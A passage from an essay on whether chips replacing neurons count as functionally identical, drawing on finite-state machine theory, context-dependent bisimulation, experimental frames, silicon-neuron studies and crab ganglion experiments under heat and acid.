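How much we can simplify a machine depends on which machine supplies its inputs. In *Symbolic Optimization of FSM Networks Based on Sequential ATPG Techniques*, Ferrandi, Fummi and colleagues (1996) put a fault into a model of the receiving machine, worked out which inputs would reveal it, and checked whether the driving machine could ever produce one. If it couldn't, they simplified the receiving machine accordingly. In their tests, a machine with 47 states shrank to 38 when driven by one machine and to 4 when driven by another.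 Presumably a crude chip could be good enough at one place in the brain and fail at another, even if the original neurons were identical.

A loop is harder because a part's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. Shirokova, Evtushenko and Laputenko (2021), in *Optimizing Components of Finite State Machines Composition*, handle two machines with feedback by considering sequences of the part's inputs and outputs together. Larrauri and Bloem reduce loops to the one-way case if all the part's outputs are visible from outside.

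An exact replacement in a loop needs to match the original only on the input histories that arise with the original in place. Its first input is the same, so its first output is the same, so its second input is the same, and so on. It therefore never receives a history outside that class. This argument fails if we allow a tolerance, because a slightly different output can lead to an input that never arose with the original, as happens with the late chip.

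Engineers can also let a replacement respond in any way to input sequences that can't occur, which they call "don't care" sequences. This would be reckless in a brain, because we can seldom show that an input is impossible rather than just unlikely. Even if we never expect the patient to have a fever, the chip should still do something fairly harmless during one.

### Equivalence relative to an environment

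*Context-Dependent Bisimulation between Processes* (Larsen 1986) develops a similar idea for computer processes that interact step by step. In each of its states, an environment permits certain actions. Two processes match relative to that environment if, whenever it permits an action that one of them can take, the other can take the same action, and the two then still match relative to the environment's new state. The processes may differ in any action the environment does not permit at that point. For A and B, a suitable environment always sends a 0 after a 1.

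Grabmayer and Murgia (2025) restate Larsen's main theorem in *Bisimilarity and Simulatability of Processes Parameterized by Join Interactions*. If one environment permits everything that another does, at each stage, then any two processes that match in the more permissive environment also match in the other. Larsen also proved a converse. Under fairly mild conditions, if an environment permits something new, some pair of processes that matched before will no longer match. So if we know only how two systems behaved in our tests, we can't safely assume that they will match on any new kind of input.

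The thesis also shows how to construct the largest environment in which two given processes count as the same. The usual procedure is to choose a class of inputs and check whether a chip matches its neuron over it. We could instead find all the inputs over which the two match, then ask whether the chip will receive only those inputs during the patient's life. Nobody could do this for a real neuron at present, but asking where the match ends is better than asking whether the chip is "the same" without qualification.

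Grabmayer and Murgia also study a weaker relation, which compares only the completed records of each process's interactions with the environment. This suits a scientist who can't control the environment one step at a time. A neuroscientist comparing recordings from two brains usually has only such records. The weaker relation sometimes counts two processes as the same when Larsen's does not, but the two relations coincide if the environment is deterministic. Grabmayer and Murgia also mention work that measures how far two programs differ in a given context, which is closer to loose identity than a yes-or-no test is.

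Larsen's method also applies to replacing a system one part at a time. In *A Compositional Protocol Verification Using Relativized Bisimulation*, Larsen and Milner (1992) used it on a system that sends messages and acknowledgements over lines that can lose or duplicate them. The sender marks each message with one of two labels and repeats it until an acknowledgement with the same label arrives. Larsen and Milner split the system into two halves, each of which could behave in very complicated ways by itself. Most of this behaviour can't occur when the halves are connected, because each half limits what the other receives.

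They therefore replaced the first half with a simpler specification that matched it within the limits set by the second. They then worked out the limits that the new first half would set, and replaced the second half with a specification that matched it within those limits. Similarly, after replacing one neuron with a chip, a surgeon should check the next chip against the signals that the first chip will send, not only those the old neuron would have sent.

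### Zeigler's experimental frame

Scientists who build simulations have a different tool for the same purpose. In the 1970s, the modelling theorist Bernard Zeigler introduced the experimental frame, which specifies the conditions under which someone observes a system or experiments on it. According to *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023), the frame consists of a generator that produces the inputs, a transducer that analyses the outputs, and an acceptor that checks whether the experimental conditions hold.

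The generator corresponds roughly to *C* in the definition of loose identity, and the transducer partly serves the same purpose as the grain *g*. The acceptor has no counterpart there, but a patient with silicon neurons would benefit from one. It would sound an alarm when a chip received inputs outside the range over which anyone had compared it with a neuron. It would have to monitor the chip itself, because the patient's surroundings might look normal. In the example of the late pulse, the outside signal at step 5 was normal.

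Later researchers extended the idea to validity frames, which define where a model gives valid results. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) includes "influencing factors" in such a frame. These are features of the environment that the model doesn't control but that can affect its behavior or where it is valid. Body temperature would be one for a silicon neuron.

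Simulation researchers don't expect a model to be right everywhere. *Modeling Simulation Concepts* (2021), a set of course notes, describes a "base model" that would be valid in all possible contexts, but adds that we will never be able to construct one. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), which concerns automated driving, similarly holds that a model can only be sufficiently valid for a particular application. A car simulation only has to predict what a car would do, but a silicon brain has a harder job because it has to go on living the patient's life, including in situations that nobody planned for.

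### Four classes for a brain

There are at least four natural places to draw the line for a brain, and they treat anaesthetics, fever and injury differently.

| Input class | Anaesthetics | Fever | Injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physically possible inputs | Inside, at any dose | Inside | Inside, including fatal injuries |
| All survivable inputs | Inside, at survivable doses | Inside, unless fatal | Inside, unless fatal |
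| Normal sensory life | Usually outside | Outside for a day, inside for a lifetime | Only minor injuries inside |
| Laboratory tasks | Outside, unless the task involves them | Outside | Outside |

If *C* contains all physically possible inputs, including hammer blows, it is the class that strict functional identity requires. This seems to be the wrong standard for almost any purpose, since a replacement neuron would fail it merely because it could survive boiling.

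The class of survivable inputs is more reasonable but still very demanding. It includes a fever of 40 °C, a concussion, many strokes, and drugs that chemists haven't invented yet. A chip must let the patient lose consciousness under propofol and must falter when the oxygen supply drops. It must also take part in recovery from brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Ronald Endicott's extensive evidence that different neural structures can come to serve the same psychological function after damage. A chip that copied its neuron's present job perfectly but could never take on part of another job would fail to meet this requirement.

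It is also hard to say which inputs are survivable, because this depends partly on how the brain responds. A patient with neurons might die of a lack of oxygen that a patient with battery-powered chips would survive. We can avoid this difficulty by counting only the inputs the patient would have survived with her own neurons. Even then, the class of survivable inputs would grow whenever doctors learned to treat something that used to be fatal.

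When most people imagine a silicon brain working as before, they probably have in mind the inputs of normal sensory life. The chip must respond properly to whatever sights, sounds and touches cause in the brain. Taken literally, this class excludes the effects of coffee, hunger and a bad night's sleep, because these affect neurons without going through the senses in the usual way, but we would surely want to include them.

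The length of time matters too, because most people have a fever at some point in their lives, even though they don't have one on most days. An 80-year life contains about 700,000 hours, so a chip required to match during 99 percent of them could still go wrong for 7,000 hours, or around 290 days. Those errors might well come during serious illnesses and operations, when they would do the patient the most harm.

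Laboratory tasks seem to involve the smallest class of inputs. A volunteer might press a button when a light appears, and a chip might only have to preserve the right responses within the experiment's tolerance. But experimenters don't control the volunteer's thoughts, so her neurons may receive much more varied inputs than the task itself provides. Some laboratory inputs, such as electrode stimulation and artificially timed flashes, are also rare in ordinary life, so a chip that worked throughout an ordinary life could still fail in an experiment.

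### Choosing the class to get the answer

One could object that this makes functional identity too easy to obtain. A dead unit that always outputs 0 matches A on one of the 1,024 sequences, the one with no 1s. Any two systems that respond identically to even one input are functionally identical relative to some class of inputs. If an advocate of silicon brains excludes anaesthetics merely because chips don't respond to them, her claim that the chip matches the neuron over the remaining inputs is true but uninteresting. At the extreme, she could restrict the class to the inputs that one person actually receives.

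The objection succeeds unless we have a reason for restricting the class of inputs other than the agreement itself. Engineers often have one, because the machine supplying the inputs physically cannot produce the other sequences. If we exclude adjacent 1s only because we have observed that A and B agree without them, we have chosen the class to suit the result. But if a B unit supplies the inputs, the circuit itself excludes those sequences, because the unit cannot produce adjacent 1s.

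Such facts only partly limit the inputs a brain can receive. The skull protects it from knocks and the blood-brain barrier keeps out many chemicals, but neither guarantees that it will receive only the inputs of a normal life.

### Laws with exceptions

Limiting the inputs has some support in philosophy. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that psychology and economics, which he called special sciences, don't reduce to physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a mental kind would correspond in physics only to a list of all its possible physical forms, joined by "or". Such a list is very unlikely to be a kind in any physical science or to appear in a physical law.

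Fodor also held that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions, unlike those of basic physics. A psychological law may link one mental state to another, but each state can occur in different physical forms. Occasionally the first occurs in a form that doesn't lead to any form of the second, and the psychological law fails, though no physical law does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Pylyshyn that shows how useful these laws can still be. An American pedestrian sees a car accident, rushes to a phone and dials a 9 and a 1. We can predict with great confidence that he will dial another 1. People can see an accident, learn the emergency number and press a button in countless physical ways, so we would miss the pattern if we considered only nerves and muscles. The prediction would fail if he fainted first, but nobody would conclude it was worthless. A psychologist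 who compares a silicon pedestrian with a biological one only when both are awake and well applies the same limits she already applies to people.

But Fodor's account doesn't specify which failures to treat as exceptions. If a chip keeps a patient awake under propofol, we could say that a physical detail has interfered with psychology, or that the chip was never a duplicate. If every mismatch could be an exception, no evidence would count against the claim that the chip is a duplicate.

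David Lewis replied to Putnam that claims of identity are relative to a domain, so pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Philosophers who developed this reply often used the example of temperature, which is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but the mean of their maximum kinetic energy in a solid, where molecules can only vibrate in place. The distinction between gases and solids is independent of any need to save the theory of temperature, and we would like an equally independent distinction between normal and abnormal inputs to a brain.

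Narrowing the inputs over which two systems must agree also limits what we can predict from their agreement. If a chip matches its neuron only while the patient is pressing buttons in a laboratory, we can't predict how she will behave in other situations. Similarly, Ned Block warned that if we defined psychological kinds narrowly enough to identify each with a specific neural kind, psychology would lose most of its generalizations across different physical forms.

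### Different eyes, the same function

In *The functional unity of special science kinds*, Weiskopf suggests a way to tell a useful category from an arbitrary one. He thinks almost any meaningful description picks out a property, such as being either an electron or a bumblebee, but a kind has to support many regularities that hold together because of some underlying principle or mechanism rather than by chance.

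Weiskopf's main example is lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated cells reduce the signals from their neighbours. This sharpens edges in an image. In the eye of a horseshoe crab, branches from the output cells form what looks like a random tangle and inhibit neighbouring units using histamine. In the mammalian retina, neatly layered cells inhibit their neighbours using GABA. Weiskopf says the crab's mechanism could not work if it were transplanted into a vertebrate retina. Yet both animals seem to see Mach bands, illusory light or dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. On the standard account, lateral inhibition explains both the sharper edges and the stripes, though Weiskopf notes that the account may be wrong about Mach bands.

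Engineers have also built silicon retinas with lateral inhibition, and their electrical responses resemble those of biological retinas. Compounds that block neurotransmitter release have no effect on the silicon retinas, because these contain no neurotransmitters. Weiskopf takes this as evidence that the mechanisms differ, not that the silicon version fails to perform lateral inhibition. In effect, he uses the retinas' responses to patterns of light to judge whether they share a function, and their responses to the compounds to show that this function has more than one physical form.

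This seems right for retinas, because an eye's job is to respond to light, and we can say so before finding out what the silicon version can do. The class also has regularities that nobody put into it. For example, a researcher who built a retina only to sharpen edges might discover that it also produced something like Mach bands. Neither point holds for A and B if we have defined their class by deleting every sequence on which they disagree.

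It is less clear what a brain's job is. Seeing, remembering and talking are obvious candidates, but so are falling asleep and recovering from a blow to the head. We could use the body's regulation of itself to decide which inputs count. The body normally keeps the brain's temperature, salts and glucose within fairly narrow limits, and in a fever it raises its target temperature, so an ordinary fever would count. General anaesthetics would not, and injuries would partly count, because neurons and glia have responses that help with repair. The boundary would still be blurred, but it would be based on how animals work and not on what silicon can do.

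This boundary would also be wrong for a surgeon. A patient whose chips matched her neurons perfectly over this class of inputs could recover from the flu, but anaesthetics would not put her to sleep if she needed her appendix removed. The surgeon therefore has good reason to include anaesthetics, while a psychologist studying memory in healthy adults has good reason to leave them out.

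## Experiments on matching neurons and circuits inside and outside the tested range

Nobody can test a chip on every input in a class, whichever class we choose. Researchers who build artificial neurons, or fit computer models to living ones, match the responses to some inputs and hope the match will hold for others. Some have also tested inputs unlike those they used for matching. Biologists have run similar tests on crabs, whose nerve circuits can behave alike in normal conditions but differently under stress.

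### Silicon neurons

Mahowald and Douglas's 1991 silicon neuron copied the spiking pattern of a cortical cell with an analog circuit, whose voltages varied continuously instead of standing for 1s and 0s. *Optimal solid state neurons* (Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) describes early designs like this as a search for useful principles in biology, not an attempt to copy a cell in complete detail. The channels in a neuron's membrane have gates that go from closed to open over a range of voltages, and the width of this range varies between types of neuron. The paper points out that in conventional silicon designs, the physics of the transistors fixes this width, so it is the same for every gate.

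Abu-Hassan and colleagues got round this by adding up the currents from several small circuits, each of which switches on at a different voltage. The combined current from nine circuits closely reproduced the measured curve for a real channel. By building a circuit for each main type of channel, they could try to match particular living cells.

The researchers used two kinds of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus and one from a part of the brain stem that helps control breathing. They kept the cells alive in slices of brain, injected a varying current into the cell body and recorded the voltage. Each neuron received 60 ten-second current patterns that mixed sudden steps with irregular oscillations. A computer then searched for the channel settings that best reproduced a little under one second of a recording, and the researchers used those settings to predict the rest of that recording and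 the responses to other patterns.

They concluded that their artificial neurons respond "nearly identically" to biological ones, with 94 to 97 percent agreement. They calculated agreement by dividing the typical (root-mean-square) voltage error by the full voltage range and subtracting the result from 100 percent. The full range corresponds to about 145 mV in the living cell, so 94 percent agreement means a typical error of nearly 9 mV.

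This measure penalizes missed spikes very little. Suppose a neuron stays at its resting voltage except for ten spikes a second, each of which raises the voltage by 100 mV for 1 ms. A dead circuit that stayed at the resting voltage would be wrong by 100 mV for one hundredth of the time. Its mean squared error would be 0.01 × 100², or 100, so its typical error would be 10 mV and it would score 93 percent.

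Abu-Hassan and colleagues also give a spike coincidence factor, which measures how often two cells spike at nearly the same time. It usually includes a correction for chance, so that unrelated spikes score about zero and a perfect match scores 100 percent. The factor was 29 and 43 percent in two tests for the hippocampal neuron, and 71 and 56 percent for the respiratory neuron. These figures are much less impressive, and they are more relevant to a replacement argument because a neuron affects other cells largely through its spikes.

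The low scores don't necessarily mean the copies were bad, because a living neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way each time it receives the same current. The researchers note that random fluctuations shift the times of a cell's spikes under a constant current, which is why they preferred to test their copies with complicated currents. To judge whether 29 percent is a poor score, we would need to know how the neuron scored against itself when it received the same current twice.

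The copy of the respiratory neuron made its largest errors when currents pushed the voltage below its resting level more strongly than any current in the one second of recording used for fitting. An earlier test by the same team suggests why. The team fitted a simpler version of its equations, with three types of channel, to voltages it generated with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The agreement was 96.4 percent, and the spike coincidence factor was 97 percent in one test and 91 percent in another. The target had no noise and no unknown channels, but the copy still went wrong during strong downward steps. The fitted data included only weak downward steps, which didn't fully determine the settings that matter at low voltages. Different settings could fit the data about equally well and give different predictions outside its range.

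These experiments left out many kinds of input. Drugs blocked the signals from other neurons, and all the current went into the cell body, whereas in a living brain most signals arrive on the dendrites. The researchers accept that they would have to add a second compartment to represent active dendrites. Ten minutes of recording is also too short to reveal the changes that other experimenters have found in single neurons over several hours.

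The researchers compared living cells with traces they got by solving the chip's equations on an ordinary computer, not with recordings from the physical chip. They had checked a three-channel version of the equations against a physical chip, and the two agreed very well, apart from small timing errors that later corrected themselves. This gives good reason to expect the hardware to match living cells about as well as the equations do.

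### Devices that touch living cells

The first chip in a replacement scenario has to exchange signals with living tissue, unlike an artificial neuron on a laboratory bench. Keene and colleagues took a step toward this in 2020 with an artificial synapse that responds to dopamine. *Bio‐Plausible Multimodal Learning with Emerging Neuromorphic Devices* (2024) explains how it works. Cells from a laboratory line called PC-12 release dopamine next to an electrode in the device. The dopamine loses electrons at the electrode, which changes the device's conductance, and this conductance serves as the synapse's strength. Fluid flows past the cells through a narrow channel. Slow flow lets dopamine build up, so the device keeps a memory of it, while fast flow carries the dopamine away and the device recovers.

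The device therefore reacts to real molecules, which a chip with purely electrical inputs can't do. But it copies only one effect of one transmitter, and it relies on flowing fluid to remove dopamine, whereas a brain takes dopamine back into cells. *Multifunctional Organic Materials, Devices, and Mechanisms for Neuroscience, Neuromorphic Computing, and Bioelectronics* (2025) mentions work with several neurotransmitters together, but that is still far from matching a neuron, which has thousands of kinds of protein that an unfamiliar drug might affect.

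According to *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* (2026), Juzekaeva and colleagues used a single organic memristor to link two living cortical neurons that had no natural connection, in slices of rat brain. At first the memristor's resistance was high, so a spike in the first neuron raised the second neuron's voltage without making it spike. As the experimenters kept stimulating the first neuron, the resistance gradually fell. When it reached about half its starting value, the second neuron began to spike reliably in response to the first.

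This resembles the way a real synapse strengthens through use, and there was a living cell at each end. But the two cells had never been connected, so there was no original synapse to compare the device with. The experiment shows that an artificial link can carry a signal and grow stronger, but not that it would do what a particular biological link would have done. According to *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* (2025), such devices mimic some features of synapses, including their sensitivity to the timing of spikes, but do not yet fully replicate key synaptic behaviours.

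The same review describes artificial networks that stimulate living neurons and cerebral organoids (small clumps of brain tissue grown in a dish) with realistic patterns of spikes in real time. This partly answers Ned Block's worry about speed but not his worry about space, since the equipment doesn't have to fit in the space a neuron occupied.

Living tissue can also respond to a device that doesn't match any particular neuron. Harikesh and colleagues made artificial neurons from organic transistors, which work by moving both ions and electrons. *Nanoenabled Trainable Systems* (2022) reports that they used one to influence the response of a Venus flytrap, which has no neurons. A successful connection to living tissue is therefore weak evidence of functional identity, because many different signals might have produced the same response.

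### Models fitted to neurons and to visual cortex

Other researchers train a computer model to predict what a neuron will do and test how good the predictions are, without building a device.

*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes a study that measured a neuron's complexity by training an artificial neural network on a detailed simulation of it. The network receives the simulated neuron's inputs and has to reproduce both its spikes and its voltage between spikes. A neuron counts as more complex if a network of a given size has more difficulty doing this. Networks with 128 units per layer did worse on a human cortical neuron than on the corresponding rat neuron at every depth tested. The proposed explanation is that human neurons have larger and more elaborate dendrites, and that some of their synaptic channels respond more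 steeply to voltage.

A network that copied a rat neuron well enough might therefore be too small for a human one. A network can also score high while producing many false spikes. The score is the area under a curve (AUC) that compares correct detections with false alarms, and it is 1 for a perfect network and normally 0.5 for one that guesses. Suppose a neuron spikes once a second and the network decides, for each millisecond, whether there is a spike. If it detects 90 percent of the spikes and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other milliseconds, its AUC could be about 0.95. But a second contains 999 milliseconds without a spike, so the network would produce about ten false spikes for every real one.

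The target here is also a simulation, not a living cell, so this is another chain of near matches.

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, used recordings from living mice to model activity in the visual cortex, and deliberately tested the model outside its training range. A foundation model is a large model that researchers train once on a lot of varied data and then adapt to particular cases.

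The mice watched videos with their heads held still but were free to walk on a treadmill. A fluorescent protein in their neurons showed which cells were active. The researchers trained the core of the model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then kept the core fixed and fitted the rest of the model to four new mice. These other parts account for the mouse's gaze direction, running and pupil size, and link the core's output to each neuron. The researchers used only natural videos for training, but tested the model on new videos and also on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving patterns of noise and fields of randomly moving dots.

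They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median score for new videos was above 0.65. For the striped patches, it was above 0.55 with 16 minutes of data. Squared, these scores mean that the model accounted for roughly 42 and 30 percent of the variation that a perfect model could have predicted. Models trained separately for each mouse needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

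The model also reproduced some well-known properties of the cells. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a certain angle. For the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preferences, the model's estimate of the best angle was typically 4° from the measured angle.

So a match can extend beyond the inputs used for fitting, which is a counterexample to the view that a copy will be useless as soon as anything new happens. The variety of natural videos probably helped. They contain edges, spots and movement in every direction, so a striped patch combines features already present in the fitting data. By contrast, the one second of data that Abu-Hassan and colleagues used for fitting contained nothing like the strongest downward currents.

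But the new stimuli were also images on a screen in front of a healthy, awake mouse. Of the four classes for a brain, they fall within normal sensory life, and mostly within laboratory tasks. The comparison was also coarse-grained. In most of the recordings, the microscope measured each neuron between six and seven times a second, so the model could not learn the timing of individual spikes. Correlation ignores overall size, so doubling every prediction would not change the score.

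A more basic problem is that a model can predict the responses of tissue without being able to replace it. Wang and colleagues' model receives a video and some facts about the mouse's eyes and movements and produces a list of numbers, whereas the visual cortex exchanges spikes and chemicals with other parts of the brain. During the recordings, the mouse used its own cortex to see, so errors in the model had no effect on the mouse. A replacement would be part of a closed loop, where such errors could spread.

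The scoring also sets aside activity that varies when the mouse sees the same video again. This is fair for measuring how well the model predicts responses to images, but some of that activity may be signals from elsewhere in the brain, which a replacement would have to handle. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) makes a similar choice at an earlier stage. Its data came from 29,608 neurons, but the analysis covers only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images, and a replacement for the visual cortex would have to cover the others too.

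Wang and colleagues don't claim to have made a replacement. They write that their model covers only parts of the mouse visual system, and only while the animal is passively watching.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Crabs and lobsters have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the muscles of the stomach. It is convenient for experiments because it has few neurons, biologists know how they connect, and it keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. In one of these, the pyloric rhythm, the neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order: first the PD neurons, then the single LP neuron, then the PY neurons.

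Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm. They used a simplified model with three neurons and seven synapses. Two of the neurons had five versions each and the third had six. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the other three could have six. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits (5⁶ × 6⁴).

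About 20 percent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and required a circuit to be within two standard deviations of the lobster average on every feature. Of all the model circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 percent, passed.

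These successful circuits differed greatly in their synapses and neurons. Most synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum, which is strong enough to more or less fix the receiving cell's voltage while the synapse is active. The main exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was nearly always weak. All 150 combinations of model neurons appeared among the successful circuits.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, which addresses the objection that the first was too easy because it allowed a full cycle to last from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. They picked three rhythms, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for circuits that came within 10 percent of one of them on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, respectively, and most of the synapses still varied over the whole range.

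Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to find out how real circuits work. Their concern is reasonable, since Prinz and colleagues themselves call their circuits only semi-realistic. A simulation can show that different settings could give the same rhythm, but not that real lobsters differ in this way. However, Prinz and colleagues cite some direct evidence of variation, from measurements in which the amounts of some channels in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals.

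The general result also appears in a different kind of model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties* (2026) describes a set of model pyloric circuits that all had similar timing, although seven of their 15 settings varied over more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

By the definition of loose identity, many of these circuits count as the same if the output is the timing of bursts, the conditions are normal and the tolerance is 10 percent. They are not functional isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, because their neurons and synapses don't correspond. Someone building a replacement from different parts might therefore have a lot of freedom in designing it. But Prinz and colleagues did not test the circuits under the influence of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons and synapses behave, and they add that fewer circuits might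 be acceptable if they had to work under those conditions too.

### Heat and acid

Real ganglia show what can happen outside normal conditions. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, took stomatogastric ganglia from 15 crabs and changed the acidity of the surrounding salt water. They started at a pH of 7.8 and went down to 5.5 or up to 10.4, in steps of about half a unit every 15 minutes. (A lower pH means more acid, and each whole unit is a tenfold change in the concentration of hydrogen ions.)

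All 15 ganglia had a normal rhythm at pH 7.8, and the rhythms generally persisted between pH 6.1 and 8.8. Hydrogen ion concentration changes roughly 500-fold across that range, and many ion channels work quite differently at its two extremes. The researchers were surprised by how little the rhythm changed. At pH 5.5, however, 14 of the 15 ganglia stopped firing. At pH 10.4, the response varied between animals, with one ganglion keeping a strong rhythm while another's became slow and weak.

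The ganglion that drives the crab's heart responded more variably to acid. At pH 5.5, only 6 of 15 heart ganglia became less rhythmic, and 3 kept a normal rhythm under every condition. The heart ganglion was more sensitive than the stomach ganglion to high pH and less sensitive to low pH, though the two have almost the same set of genes for ion channels.

Moving the pH outside the normal range could start new activity as well as stop existing activity. The stomatogastric ganglion can produce a second, slower rhythm, which is often absent in a dish. In 10 of the 15 preparations, something like this rhythm appeared at a pH of 8.8 or above. A replacement that copied only the pyloric rhythm would not have reproduced this activity.

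Tests on separate parts would not have predicted the behaviour of the whole circuit either. In strong acid, the voltage of the LP neuron rose in the intact circuit but hardly changed when the researchers used a drug to block most of the synapses. A chip that copied the partly isolated LP neuron would also need to respond correctly to its neighbours to behave like LP once connected.

Haley and colleagues think the animals almost certainly responded differently to extreme pH because their underlying conductances differed, in the way Prinz and colleagues explored. This is a plausible inference, but Haley's team recorded voltages and spikes, not conductances. The ganglia also weren't perfectly matched at the start. Those with slower rhythms at normal pH tended to have slower rhythms at extreme pH, so some of the difference was visible before the stress.

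Temperature has a similar effect. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range*, report that the pyloric rhythm speeds up as a crab's ganglion warms, but each group of neurons keeps its place in the cycle. At high enough temperatures, the rhythm breaks down, or "crashes". They also discuss evidence that the crash temperature depends partly on the environment. The safe range also varies between species. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* (2023) found a regular rhythm over a span of about 30 °C in two other crab species, wider than in the species tested before.

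Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, changed temperature and pH together. They warmed ganglia from 29 crabs in steps from 11 °C towards 35 °C, with fifteen at normal pH, eight in an acidic solution at about pH 6.25 and six in a basic solution at about pH 10.

Up to 25 °C, the three groups of neurons kept the same relative timing whatever the pH. The rhythm failed at lower temperatures in acid and in base than at normal pH. In the examples shown, two ganglia at normal pH became disrupted at 31 and 35 °C, two in acid at 23 and 27 °C, and two in base at 25 and 27 °C. So a ganglion might tolerate 29 °C or a pH of 6.25 alone, but not both together.

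Whether the groups matched in the milder range depends on how finely they are compared. The relative timing of the bursts was the same, but at 11 and 15 °C the LP neuron produced fewer spikes per burst in the basic solution. A researcher who looked only at the order and timing of the bursts would have missed this early sign that the circuits were in different states.

The result is a problem for testing a chip by varying one condition at a time. Suppose 20 conditions matter, such as temperature, acidity and chemical concentrations, and we want to try each at five levels. Varying one condition while keeping the others normal would take only 81 tests, including one in which everything is normal. Testing every combination would take 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. Most of these combinations would never arise in a patient, but illness often changes several conditions at once.

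### Why matched circuits come apart

Two circuits can agree in one range and disagree in another. Suppose a circuit's rhythm depends only on the total of two electric currents, and that for every 10 °C of warming, the first current doubles and the second triples. At 11 °C, circuit A has 8 units of the first current and 2 of the second, while circuit B has 2 and 8. The rhythm stops if the total goes above 60 units.

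| Temperature | Total in A | Total in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 °C | 10 | 10 | Same rhythm |
| 16 °C | 14.8 | 16.7 | Slightly different |
| 21 °C | 22 | 28 | Clearly different |
| 31 °C | 50 | 80 | B stops |

No test at 11 °C that measures only the rhythm can distinguish these circuits, because many pairs of currents add up to the same total. Real circuits have far more settings than their rhythms have features, as *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) explains, so many different circuits can produce much the same activity. Their dispositions differ even under normal conditions, but those conditions don't reveal the difference.

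Two biological circuits can also differ in this way. The crabs' ganglia consist of the same kinds of cells, with the same kinds of channels and transmitters, and can share a normal rhythm, yet they respond differently to extreme conditions. So we can't infer from a chip's good performance in normal conditions that it will match its neuron during a fever.

But if we know how each current depends on temperature, one measurement at a second temperature is enough to find both currents. In circuit A, the currents *x* and *y* satisfy *x* + *y* = 10 at 11 °C and 2*x* + 3*y* = 22 at 21 °C, so *x* is 8 and *y* is 2. We can then predict the total at any other temperature. A few well-chosen stresses can therefore be more informative than many tests under normal conditions. A real neuron has many more unknowns, though, and we might be wrong about how they depend on temperature or have left some out.

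Whether a silicon ganglion counts as a duplicate depends on what it is supposed to match. If a crab's own ganglion would have lasted until 35 °C, a silicon replacement that crashes at 31 °C fails to duplicate it. But another healthy crab's ganglion might also crash at 31 °C, and we would not say that it lacked the function of a crab's ganglion. We can allow as much variation as we find between healthy animals if the replacement only has to work as well as a normal ganglion, but we need a much smaller tolerance if it has to preserve what the original crab would have done.

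Differences between isolated ganglia may exaggerate the differences between whole animals. Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder (2019), in *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, note that experiments in a dish usually remove the hormones and sensory signals that help an animal respond to disturbances. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) found that combinations of neuromodulators at moderate concentrations made the pyloric rhythms of different animals more alike. So the body may partly compensate for differences between circuits, and it might do the same for a slightly inaccurate chip if the chip responded correctly to those neuromodulators.

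### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments replaced a large part of a brain. Abu-Hassan and colleagues compared equations with single cells that stayed in place. Juzekaeva and colleagues added one link between two neurons, and Wang and colleagues' model ran on a computer while every mouse kept its own cortex. The crab experiments compared living circuits with each other. They can't show whether the small errors of millions of chips would cancel out or build up when the chips worked together, and neither can the other experiments.

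None of them tests every input either, and a chip that passed every test could still fail on other inputs. Suppose a chip responds wrongly to 5 percent of the patterns of electric current we might choose, and we test it on 60 picked at random. The probability that it passes all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that it fails on fewer than 5 percent of patterns chosen in the same way. It would not be evidence about how the chip responds to dopamine, a fever or an anaesthetic if none of the 60 tests included them.

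A crab's ganglion would suit a stricter test because it has only one LP neuron. A researcher could record how the circuit responds to a range of temperatures and acidities, then silence LP, connect a chip in its place and repeat the whole series, including combinations not used to design the chip. This would test the replacement in a closed loop and compare the circuit's responses with those it gave before the change. The test would cover only one cell in a small ganglion, and the researcher would have to stop before the heat did permanent damage.

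## Inputs that never occur: recordings and lookup tables

A patient's brain receives only one input history in her lifetime. If a replacement has to match the brain only on that history, a device that plays back a recording of the brain's responses is enough. A recording fails if the replacement has to match the brain on every possible history up to a certain length, but a large enough lookup table succeeds because it stores a response to each one.

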